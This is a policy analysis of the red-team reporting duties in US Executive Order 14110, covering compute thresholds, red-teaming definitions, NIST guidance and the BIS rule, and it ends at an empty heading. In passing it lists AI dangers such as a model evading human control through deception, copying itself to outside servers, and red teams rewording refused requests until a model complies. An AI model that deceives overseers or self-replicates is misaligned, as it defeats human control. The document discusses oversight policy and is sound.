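# Red-team reporting duties under Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

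## The order, its reporting duty and its revocation

Executive Order 14110 was a presidential directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Most of it told federal agencies how to handle AI, but Section 4.2 also required the Commerce Department to make companies developing the most powerful AI models report their training plans, the security around their models and the results of their red-team tests. These tests are structured attempts to find a system's flaws, usually by attacking it as an adversary would. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industrial preparedness, for the power to demand the reports. Commerce ran one compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, but had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

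An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the departments and agencies of the executive branch, which must carry it out as far as the law allows. It can bind companies only by using a power over private parties that the president already holds, and in domestic economic matters that power nearly always comes from a statute. Biden could tell Commerce to write testing guidance because Commerce worked for him, but he needed a law to make an AI developer hand over its test results. An order is also easy to undo, because a president can rescind executive actions unilaterally and with immediate effect, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation noted in *Additional Recissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a commentary on a later batch of Trump's rescissions.

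The law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), described the Defense Production Act (DPA) as a Korean War-era law and the principal authority for section 4.2. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that collected the reports, explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the Act lets the president keep US industry ready to meet national defense needs. Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information from companies.

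### What section 4.2(a) required

Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contains one duty about models and another about hardware. The first required any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model" to supply information "on an ongoing basis". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. For most models, the duty applied above a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations in training.

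Covered companies had to report any training under way or planned, so the duty applied even before a company had a model. They also had to report the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the integrity of the training process against sophisticated threats. Tampering is a different risk from theft, since an intruder who alters a model during training may leave the developer with a corrupted model and no sign that anything happened.

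Companies also had to tell the government who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it outputs, so anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. Biden listed ownership and possession separately, and the owner and possessor can be different, for instance when a developer stores its weights on another firm's servers.

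The third item was the results of red-team tests, which were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency. Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on a short list of dangers, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Companies also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the model's performance on the same tests.

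The hardware duty was broader, covering any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. This meant a set of linked machines able to perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Owners had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, even if they did not intend to train a model themselves.

Section 4.2(a) required companies only to report. It set no score that a model had to reach, did not let Commerce approve or refuse a model, and did not require a company to wait for an answer after filing. If testing showed that a model could help with biological weapons, its developer had to disclose the result and whatever it had done in response, but could then release the model unless some other law prevented it. The statement of principles near the front of the order refers to mechanisms to test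 AI systems and mitigate their risks before use, but that passage sets policy for agencies and puts no duty on developers.

The uses BIS later gave for the information fit this reading. According to the Federal Register, officials would use the reports to decide whether to stimulate development of particular kinds of model, whether a model was reliable and secure enough for defense manufacturers to build into their products, and whether the government should invest in countering dangerous capabilities that developers had found. These are mostly decisions about the government's own purchases and spending.

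### From signature to revocation

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the duty. On 26 January BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The order required continuous collection of information, which a one-off survey could not provide. On 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule that would have made reporting quarterly and permanent. It accepted comments until 11 October 2024, but the rule would not bind companies until BIS issued a final version, which it had not done by the time Trump took office.

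Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) is mostly a list of the 78 orders and memoranda from Biden's term that it revokes, with the AI order at section 2(ggg).

The revocation ended the presidential direction to the Secretary of Commerce to collect these reports. It left the DPA unchanged, since a president cannot amend a statute. Trump also did not revoke Executive Order 13603, the separate order that delegated DPA powers to Commerce and to which BIS had traced its authority. He included a clause preserving any authority that the law grants to a department or agency. BIS therefore still held, on 21 January 2025, whatever power it had held over AI developers two days earlier.

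Sections 4.2(c) and (d) rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that dated from 2015. In them, Biden directed new rules that would have required US cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large AI models. Trump notified Congress of the revocation in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, which opens the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He added that the 2015 emergency remained in effect, so the legal basis for acting on foreign cyber threats remained in place after the instruction about cloud customers was revoked.

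### The reasons given, and the clean-up

In the opening section of Executive Order 14148, Trump justified the revocations of 20 January by complaining of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" programmes, border policy and "climate extremism". None of these reasons concerned AI, and he gave no separate argument for revoking any order on the list.

Three days later, Trump made an argument about AI in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He described certain existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation", called for AI systems free from ideological bias, and made it national policy to sustain American dominance in the field. He wrote that the new order revoked those policies, although Executive Order 14110 had already been revoked. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, more accurately described the new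 order's directions as building on the "day-one repeal". In July 2025, the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) added that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

That complaint is about where the order was heading. It has some force against the proposed rule, which would have turned a single survey into an ongoing obligation, but less against section 4.2 as it operated, because the section did not stop any release or require any safety measure. Trump did not mention the reporting duty in either of his January orders, so his objection to it in particular can only be inferred.

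In Executive Order 14179, Trump also told his advisers for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security to review everything agencies had done under the old order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. Where that would take time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. So if the reviewers judged the reporting programme an obstacle, Commerce was to excuse companies from it even before formally ending it. Executive Order 14148 had already set up a parallel review of actions under all 78 revoked documents, led by the heads of the president's domestic and economic policy councils.

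### The proposed rule and the survey answers

BIS still listed the proposed reporting rule in its spring 2025 agenda, after the revocation. *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), published in September, more than seven months after the revocation, reproduced highlights of that agenda, with the rule under its full title at the "Final Rule Stage". This is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish it, since agencies often carry dormant entries from one agenda to the next. Yet the same list had an entry for rescinding another of Biden's AI measures, the framework that governed exports of advanced chips, but BIS had not marked the reporting rule for removal.

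BIS most likely never completed the rule, but no formal withdrawal is known. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of Commerce's 2026 agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists the rule neither as completed nor as withdrawn. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission is inconclusive. Better evidence comes from *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. It describes the federal approach to AI as largely voluntary and asks whether Congress should consider mandatory testing before release, which would be odd if a compulsory reporting rule were in force.

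BIS already had the answers to its January 2024 survey when the order was revoked. It wrote in the Federal Register that it had used the survey to collect information responsive to section 4.2(a). Neither of Trump's January orders required Commerce to return or destroy such material. The review under Executive Order 14179 was broad enough to cover the survey, but suspending or rescinding a demand for information does not by itself undo answers already sent. The confidentiality protection that BIS cited for reports under the proposed rule did not lapse with the order, because it is part of the DPA itself, in section 705(d).

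### How Washington has sought similar information since

On 2 June 2026 Trump addressed part of the same problem with a voluntary scheme. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability in cyber operations. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), an earlier outline gave the government 90 days.

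Unlike section 4.2 of Biden's order, the 2026 framework lets developers refuse to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers do. The framework also applies later. Biden's order reached companies while they were still planning to train a model, whereas the 2026 framework applies shortly before release, when the developer has already spent its money and is planning a launch.

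The comparison is less one-sided on what the government gets to see. Section 4.2 gave it the company's own account of its tests. Access to the model lets officials run their own tests, which provide much better evidence of what the model can do, though the benchmark covers cyber capabilities and leaves out biological weapons and self-replication. Access to a finished model also does not show how the developer guarded the training run or who holds the weights. Outsiders cannot easily judge where the framework applies, because the benchmarking is classified and the order itself, as the Congressional Research Service noted, does not define a covered frontier model.

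According to the Congressional Research Service, by 9 July 2026 the administration had also required the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, a kind of compulsion that section 4.2 did not contain. The service suggested that Congress might consider this step alongside the voluntary policy of Executive Order 14409, including its effects on industry compliance.

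Such a requirement restricts access to a model that already exists. It does not in itself oblige a developer to disclose training plans or red-team results, although a company that wants the restriction lifted has good reason to answer questions. By contrast, the reporting duty in Biden's order gave officials early and regular information but no power to stop a model that worried them.

A duty set by statute would be harder to remove than section 4.2 was, because a new president could not revoke it alone. The Congressional Research Service pointed to a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. It also pointed to a 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with provisions on transparency and on security testing of the most advanced models.

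## Which models were covered

The order had two tests for which models it covered. Section 3(k) defined a dual-use foundation model largely by its capabilities, and Section 4.2(b) set a threshold of training computation above which companies had to report. The computation test mattered more in practice because a developer can estimate computation before training begins but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists.

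### The definition

The definition in the White House text has five elements, and a model had to meet all of them. Four describe how the model is built and used:

- It learned from broad data, which leaves out a system trained only on chess games or chest X-rays.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns by predicting parts of its own training data, such as the next word of a text, without labels supplied by people.
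- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, another name for the weights.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.

The size requirement has no exact minimum. A model with 7 billion parameters does not meet it, however capable the model is, while one with 20 billion presumably does.

Under the fifth element, the model must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order lists three examples. The first is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. The third is evading human control or oversight through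 deception or obfuscation, where the threat may come from the model itself and not from a person misusing it. The list begins with "such as", so other serious risks could qualify. The order does not define a high level of performance or an easy modification.

The definition's closing clause includes models even if their developers supply them with technical safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting the dangerous capability. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents is therefore still covered if the underlying model could give useful help. This rule is sensible for a reporting duty that also covered the security of model weights, since a thief who copies the weights may be able to remove the refusals.

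### The computation test

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until then, the threshold for most models was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the letter codes of DNA or proteins, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order doesn't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that specialised biology models are much smaller than general ones and bear more directly on biological weapons.

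An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition. A common approximation for the total in a training run is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or piece of a word. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

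A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the general threshold. The same model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. At 20 trillion, it needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and its developer has to report. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, roughly 318 times below the general threshold. If its training data had been mostly genetic sequences, it would have exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of about three. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those, so a model can have a very large total number of parameters and still take little compute to train.

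Whether a model was covered could depend on how operations were counted. The order defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, which could, read literally, include copying a number. BIS settled part of this in its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, which counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, in line with industry practice. If BIS had counted the pair as one, the training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have been counted as 6 × 10^25, below the reporting threshold.

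### Computing clusters

A cluster at the hardware threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations at full use. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity, and at 40 per cent the same job takes about 29 days. The owner of a reportable cluster could therefore train a reportable model in about a month. Training a model at the biological threshold would take the same cluster less than 17 minutes at full use.

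Under the order, a cluster's machines had to be in a single data centre and connected "transitively" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, so that each machine could reach every other through a chain of such links. BIS proposed raising the link speed to more than 300 gigabits per second and having owners calculate capacity "without sparsity", both of which narrow the duty. It also proposed dropping the single-site condition, which widens the duty to cover an owner who spreads one cluster over several buildings. The proposed regulation still referred to "data center networking", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers clusters joined by long-distance links between cities.

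Sparsity is a chip feature that skips multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise a peak speed that assumes half the weights are zero in a regular pattern, which doubles the figure, but developers rarely train large models that way. Number format matters as well, because a chip can process short, less precise numbers faster than long ones. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI training chip when BIS wrote its proposal, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, before any allowance for sparsity. The number of H100s needed to reach 10^20 therefore varies fourfold:

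| Number format | Counting sparsity | Without sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 50,000 chips | about 100,000 chips |
| 8-bit | about 25,000 chips | about 50,000 chips |

The order did not mention sparsity, so an owner could not be sure whether to use the chip speed with or without it. BIS's wording settled that question but did not specify the number format. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster format, and so a threshold of about 50,000 chips, provided that 8-bit arithmetic counts as suitable for training. The speed gap between formats has since grown. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in a LessWrong thread on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), put it at 4.4 times for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The choice of format does not affect the 10^26 test, because it changes how fast a chip works but not how many operations a training run needs.

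### Where the two tests disagreed

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The order's threshold applied to the computation a model "was trained using", which most naturally means the total, here 1.1 × 10^26, so the developer would have to report.

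The proposed rule is less clear. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the later stage counts as training. But the duty applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, and BIS did not say whether two stages make one run or two. A developer who treated them separately would have two runs below the threshold. Even if the stages were counted together, a short reinforcement stage of 5 × 10^24 operations would bring the total to only 9.5 × 10^25, and the model would go unreported regardless of what it had learned.

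Distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model, can leave a capable model even further below the threshold. A student with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs only 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about 83 times below the threshold, though it may have much of the teacher's skill. Including the computation used to generate the training text would not raise the total enough, since a teacher with one trillion parameters would use about 2 × 10^25 operations to produce 10 trillion tokens. The total could exceed 10^26 only if it included the teacher's own training, which neither section 4.2 nor BIS's definition of training counts toward the student. The government would at least have a report on the teacher if the same company built both models, but it might learn nothing about a student built by a different company. A student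 with fewer than 10 billion parameters would also fall outside the capability definition.

A very large model with no dangerous skill, such as a video generator trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, does not meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model, yet the provisional threshold covered "any model" above it. However, the items that companies had to report all concerned dual-use foundation models. BIS's proposal contains the same tension. Its introduction limits the duty to dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, but the text of the regulation requires companies to notify BIS based on computation alone. The video generator's developer would probably have had to notify BIS and then explain, in answer to its questions, why the model was harmless. There is a reason for this modest burden, since a developer cannot be sure that a model lacks a dangerous skill before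 training and testing it.

The biological threshold of 10^23 operations could also cover models outside the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Training a protein model with 3 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, which is over the threshold. But the model is too small to meet the definition, and its data and uses are arguably too narrow. BIS left such models out of the quarterly reporting scheme and planned to cover them in a separate survey.

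### How many companies and models

In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It added that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models. The survey plotted 81 models above 10^23 operations.

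The estimate was low even though the rule defined broadly who could be covered. BIS counted universities, research centres and other organised groups as companies, and "covered U.S. persons" included individuals in the United States and the foreign branches of American firms. The rule did not cover developers organised and located entirely abroad.

Grok-3 was the first model estimated to have exceeded 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released it in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order, so probably no publicly released model exceeded the general threshold while the order was in force. But the duty also covered models still in training, and xAI had almost certainly begun training Grok-3 before the revocation.

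In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for models posing systemic risk. It put only two above 10^26: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. The true number may be higher. Several entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25, and would exceed 10^26 if that estimate were too low by a factor of 1.6. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often infers computation from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the average error was a factor of 2.2.

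Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 training operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios for the start of 2027 were 10 and 80 models. It counted a base model and its later refinements as one model.

Evidence from late 2026 casts some doubt on steady growth in training compute. According to backslashN, Anthropic disclosed that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations, and many considerably fewer. backslashN also reported a later clarification that this included reinforcement learning. Nesov pointed out that the statement covered most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026. He guessed that the largest, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations and that several Opus models had used fewer. Had the order's threshold still applied, Anthropic could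 have released some of the most capable models of 2026 without having to report them.

### Computation as a proxy for danger

Critics had warned of this outcome when BIS asked for comments. Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that computing thresholds could miss high-performing models while burdening open-source projects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, supported mandatory reporting, but its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) recommended updating the thresholds regularly to account for better algorithms, fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given skill by a factor of three, a model that once took 1.2 × 10^26 operations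 would take 4 × 10^25, and its developer would no longer have to report it even though the danger was the same. Epoch AI has also argued that a unit of computation does not add equally to a model's capabilities at every stage of training.

Omaar's point about open-source projects is weaker, at least at the threshold of 10^26 operations. Almost half the models in Epoch AI's 2024 survey had downloadable weights, but most of those were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest downloadable models of its time, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25, or about 38% of the threshold.

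The main reply to the critics is that a regulator can use a computation threshold before there is a model to test. The order required reports on planned training, and a developer planning a run knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it will use, so it can tell whether the duty applies. A test for dangerous skills can't be run that early. Computation also tracks capability to some degree. Epoch AI called it a useful proxy, citing the link between training computation and benchmark scores. The thresholds also spare small firms without a separate exemption because, as BIS argued, small entities do not typically have the vast computing power needed to cross them.

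These reasons support using computation to decide which developers to question, but they are weaker reasons for treating a model below the threshold as safe. Because section 4.2 required only reports, the developer of a harmless model covered by mistake had some extra paperwork, whereas the government was left uninformed about a dangerous model below the threshold. Regular updates would not easily have fixed this, because BIS expected that they might limit the number of companies covered as AI spread, which implies a higher threshold, while gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it.

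California kept the same threshold in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, which applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation.

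## What counted as red-teaming and how results were reported

A developer above the computation threshold had to report its red-team results, so it needed to know which of its tests counted as red-teaming. Section 3(d) of the order defines the term as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples of flaws are harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks of misuse. The definition adds that testers often work in a controlled environment with the developer's help, and that the testing is usually done by dedicated "red teams" using adversarial methods. A test therefore had to be structured and aimed at finding flaws, but it didn't strictly have to use adversarial methods.

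### Red-teaming and other kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that produces a score. A red team adapts to the model, for instance by rewording a refused request until the model complies. A human uplift study compares how well two groups of people do at a task, such as planning the production of a pathogen, when only one group has access to a model. In an outside audit, an independent body checks a company's practices or claims. The auditor may hire a red team, or may only read documents and interview staff.

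The order gives some support for distinguishing red-teaming from other evaluations. One paragraph of Section 4.1 directed NIST to create "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", and the next directed it to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the term "red-teaming" more loosely. Its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described red-teaming as testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to assist in cyberattacks, which benchmarks and uplift studies can also test for.

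WMDP-Bio is a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), from a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, suggested that BIS ask for WMDP-Bio scores when surveying companies about red-teaming. A developer that ran the test to find out whether its model had dangerous knowledge made a structured effort to find a misuse risk. On a literal reading, that counts as red-teaming, even though software ran the whole test and nobody attacked the model. A developer that ran a general biology exam to advertise its model's skill would have a better argument for not reporting the score.

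Suppose testers submit identical job applications under different names to see whether a model ranks some ethnic groups lower. This counts as red-teaming because the order's definition gives discriminatory outputs as an example, but the order did not specifically require developers to report results on discrimination. NIST's draft guidance would probably not have changed that, since the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, noted that the draft did not help developers prevent improper bias or unlawful discrimination.

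Section 4.2 did not require developers to run red-team tests, and a company that ran none had no results to report. Until NIST's guidance existed, the order required companies to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", which left the decision to test with them. The guidelines in section 4.1 were meant "to enable" developers to run tests. The main clause is weak evidence of a duty to test. It covers the performance of "any developed dual-use foundation model" in relevant testing, which could imply that every such model had to be tested, but Biden could easily have stated that obligation.

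The company would still have had to report its training plans and security measures, and officials would have noticed that the test results were missing. Developers also had a small incentive not to test for dangerous capabilities, since they had to disclose any they found. That incentive was probably weak for the leading companies, which already shared some safety information with the government voluntarily (Bullock 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*).

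### The interim list and the NIST guidance

Companies were eventually to follow NIST's guidance, but until it existed they had to include any red-team results on four subjects: lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors, discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, using software or tools to "influence real or virtual events", and self-replication or propagation. These do not match the dangers that Biden used to define a dual-use foundation model:

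| Danger | In the model definition | On the interim list |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes, for non-state actors |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
| Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Evading human control through deception or obfuscation | Yes | No |
| Influencing real or virtual events | No | Yes |
| Self-replication or propagation | No | Yes |

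The order could therefore cover a model because of its skill with nerve agents without clearly requiring its developer to report the nerve-agent tests. Self-replication is related to evading human control, since a model that has copied itself to outside servers is harder to shut down, but a model can also deceive its overseers without copying itself. The item on influencing events is the vaguest. It may refer to models that act through software, such as by sending emails or operating machinery, or it may refer to propaganda.

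BIS was inconsistent about whether red-teaming covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its press release of 9 September 2024 included them, but its Federal Register notice two days later repeated the interim list, which included biological weapons but not the other three.

Biden gave NIST 270 days to write the guidance, making it due on 26 July 2024. NIST released a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) that day and took comments until 9 September, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). NIST released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order, and invited comments until 15 March in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). No final version is known, and Werner's trade article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse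 Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still called the document a draft in a March 2026 update. The interim list therefore probably applied until the order was revoked, because a draft open for comment is hard to describe as guidance that NIST had developed.

The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), was voluntary guidance from a unit inside NIST. Its glossary copies the order's definition of red-teaming, but its recommendations use the word more narrowly. The practice called "Red-team safeguards" is to test whether attackers could get past the protections a developer has added, while evaluating a model's capabilities on tasks relevant to misuse is a separate practice. The institute advised developers to choose red teams for their expertise and independence, give them at least as much information as an attacker would have,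 and record each team's goal, level of access, resources and time along with the results.

If Commerce had tied the reporting duty to this narrower usage, a developer could have argued that a plain capability test was an evaluation and so not reportable. Moving from the interim list to the guidance would also have added chemical weapons, since the draft had appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. But the draft dealt only with deliberate misuse and excluded accidental harms, so a model that copied itself without anyone's instruction would arguably no longer have been covered.

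The introduction to BIS's proposed rule repeats the interim list, but the regulation itself would require only results in "relevant AI red-team testing", with no list and no mention of NIST. METR proposed restoring both. Its wording would still have left chemical and nuclear weapons off the list, but METR separately suggested that BIS ask how well developers could detect deceptive models.

METR also objected to a phrase that BIS had taken from the order, which asked companies to describe "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests". On many such tests, a higher score means a more dangerous model. For example, if a test counts how many steps of a weapons protocol a model gets right, raising the score from 40 to 70 per cent improves the model's performance but reduces public safety. The word "mitigations" makes the intended meaning fairly clear, but METR proposed writing "improve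 safety" instead.

### The January 2024 survey

BIS's existing regulations required companies to report information only when BIS sent them a survey, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explained in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024). BIS sent the January 2024 survey under those regulations and later called it a pilot.

The survey apparently went well beyond red-teaming in the strict sense, judging by an industry group's complaints. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) recommended changes to the questions about general performance benchmarks and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It also wanted the questions to put less weight on the idea of a "pause" in development or deployment, and to reflect the limited role of external evaluators, who in its view could not usually judge whether a model was fit to release.

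In October 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. A month earlier, BIS had written that all or virtually all models in use fell below the reporting threshold. These statements can both be true, because the survey also went to companies that were still planning to train a model above the threshold. Such a company could have reported tests on its existing models, or it could have tested an unreleased model partway through training. The first explanation seems more likely, because companies had already published red-team results for smaller models and could easily have sent the same material to BIS.

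Commerce did not name the companies, say how many had reported, or describe the models, the tests, the results or any official response. The statement is evidence that companies complied to some degree, but it came in a press release listing the department's achievements, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government learned anything that the companies had not already published.

### How quarterly reporting would have worked

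If BIS had finalised its proposal unchanged in early 2025, a US company planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations from August to November 2025 would first have had to email BIS a notice by 15 April. Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering the next six months. The January notice would have covered only the period to mid-July, before the run began.

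BIS then sends questions, and it has no deadline for doing so. If they arrive on 1 May, Alder has 30 calendar days to answer, until 31 May. If BIS finds the notice or the answers incomplete, Alder has 14 days to resubmit, and BIS can repeat this until it is satisfied. If BIS wants an answer clarified, Alder has seven days but may ask for more time. BIS had to ask about the order's three reporting items and about any other information on safety, reliability or national security risks. Its questions could also cover other topics. BIS attributed the fourth, catch-all item to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, which does not contain it.

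In May Alder has no model to test, so it can report its plans and security measures but no red-team results for this model. It sends further notices in July and October, and another in January 2026 because the run continued into the final quarter of 2025. If Alder tests the model in December and releases it the same month, BIS may not see the results until February, when Alder answers the questions that follow its January notice. The proposal therefore gave BIS early notice of a training run but did not ensure that BIS saw the developer's test results before release.

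If Alder plans no more large runs, it must then affirm in each of the next seven quarters that it has nothing to report. The first affirmation is due on 15 April 2026 and the last on 15 October 2027.

These affirmations have a drafting flaw. Under the regulation, BIS sends questions after a company gives notice of a training run or a cluster. If Alder found a dangerous capability in a test in May 2026, it could truthfully affirm that it had no such activity, and BIS might never ask about the result. But BIS's introduction describes the affirmation as a statement that the company has no "additions, updates, or changes" to its last report, which would cover the new result. BIS would have needed to settle which version applied.

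### Penalties and confidentiality

A company that failed to notify BIS could be forced to produce the information or be criminally prosecuted, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). Bullock also mentioned possible civil penalties. Under Section 705 of the DPA, the maximum criminal penalty for a wilful failure is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a training run above 10^26 operations, so any deterrent effect came mainly from the risk of a public prosecution and of prison for individuals.

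BIS promised to treat everything submitted as confidential under section 705(d), which forbids publication or disclosure unless the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense. The trade groups CCIA (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also asked for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. That act already exempts trade secrets and records protected by another statute, so an express exemption would have reassured companies more than it protected their information.

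Theft was a more serious worry, and industry and safety groups largely agreed about it. Under the proposal, companies would email their notices. A notice alone would reveal when a company planned to train its next large model. SIIA considered email unsuitable and warned against sending an encrypted attachment and its password to the same inbox. METR asked for end-to-end encryption and strict access controls. The law firm Hinckley Allen, in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, asked how the government would protect the data from foreign states after the Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon cyberattacks. BIS had acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on storing it, but had not yet described any safeguards.

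### The dispute over burden

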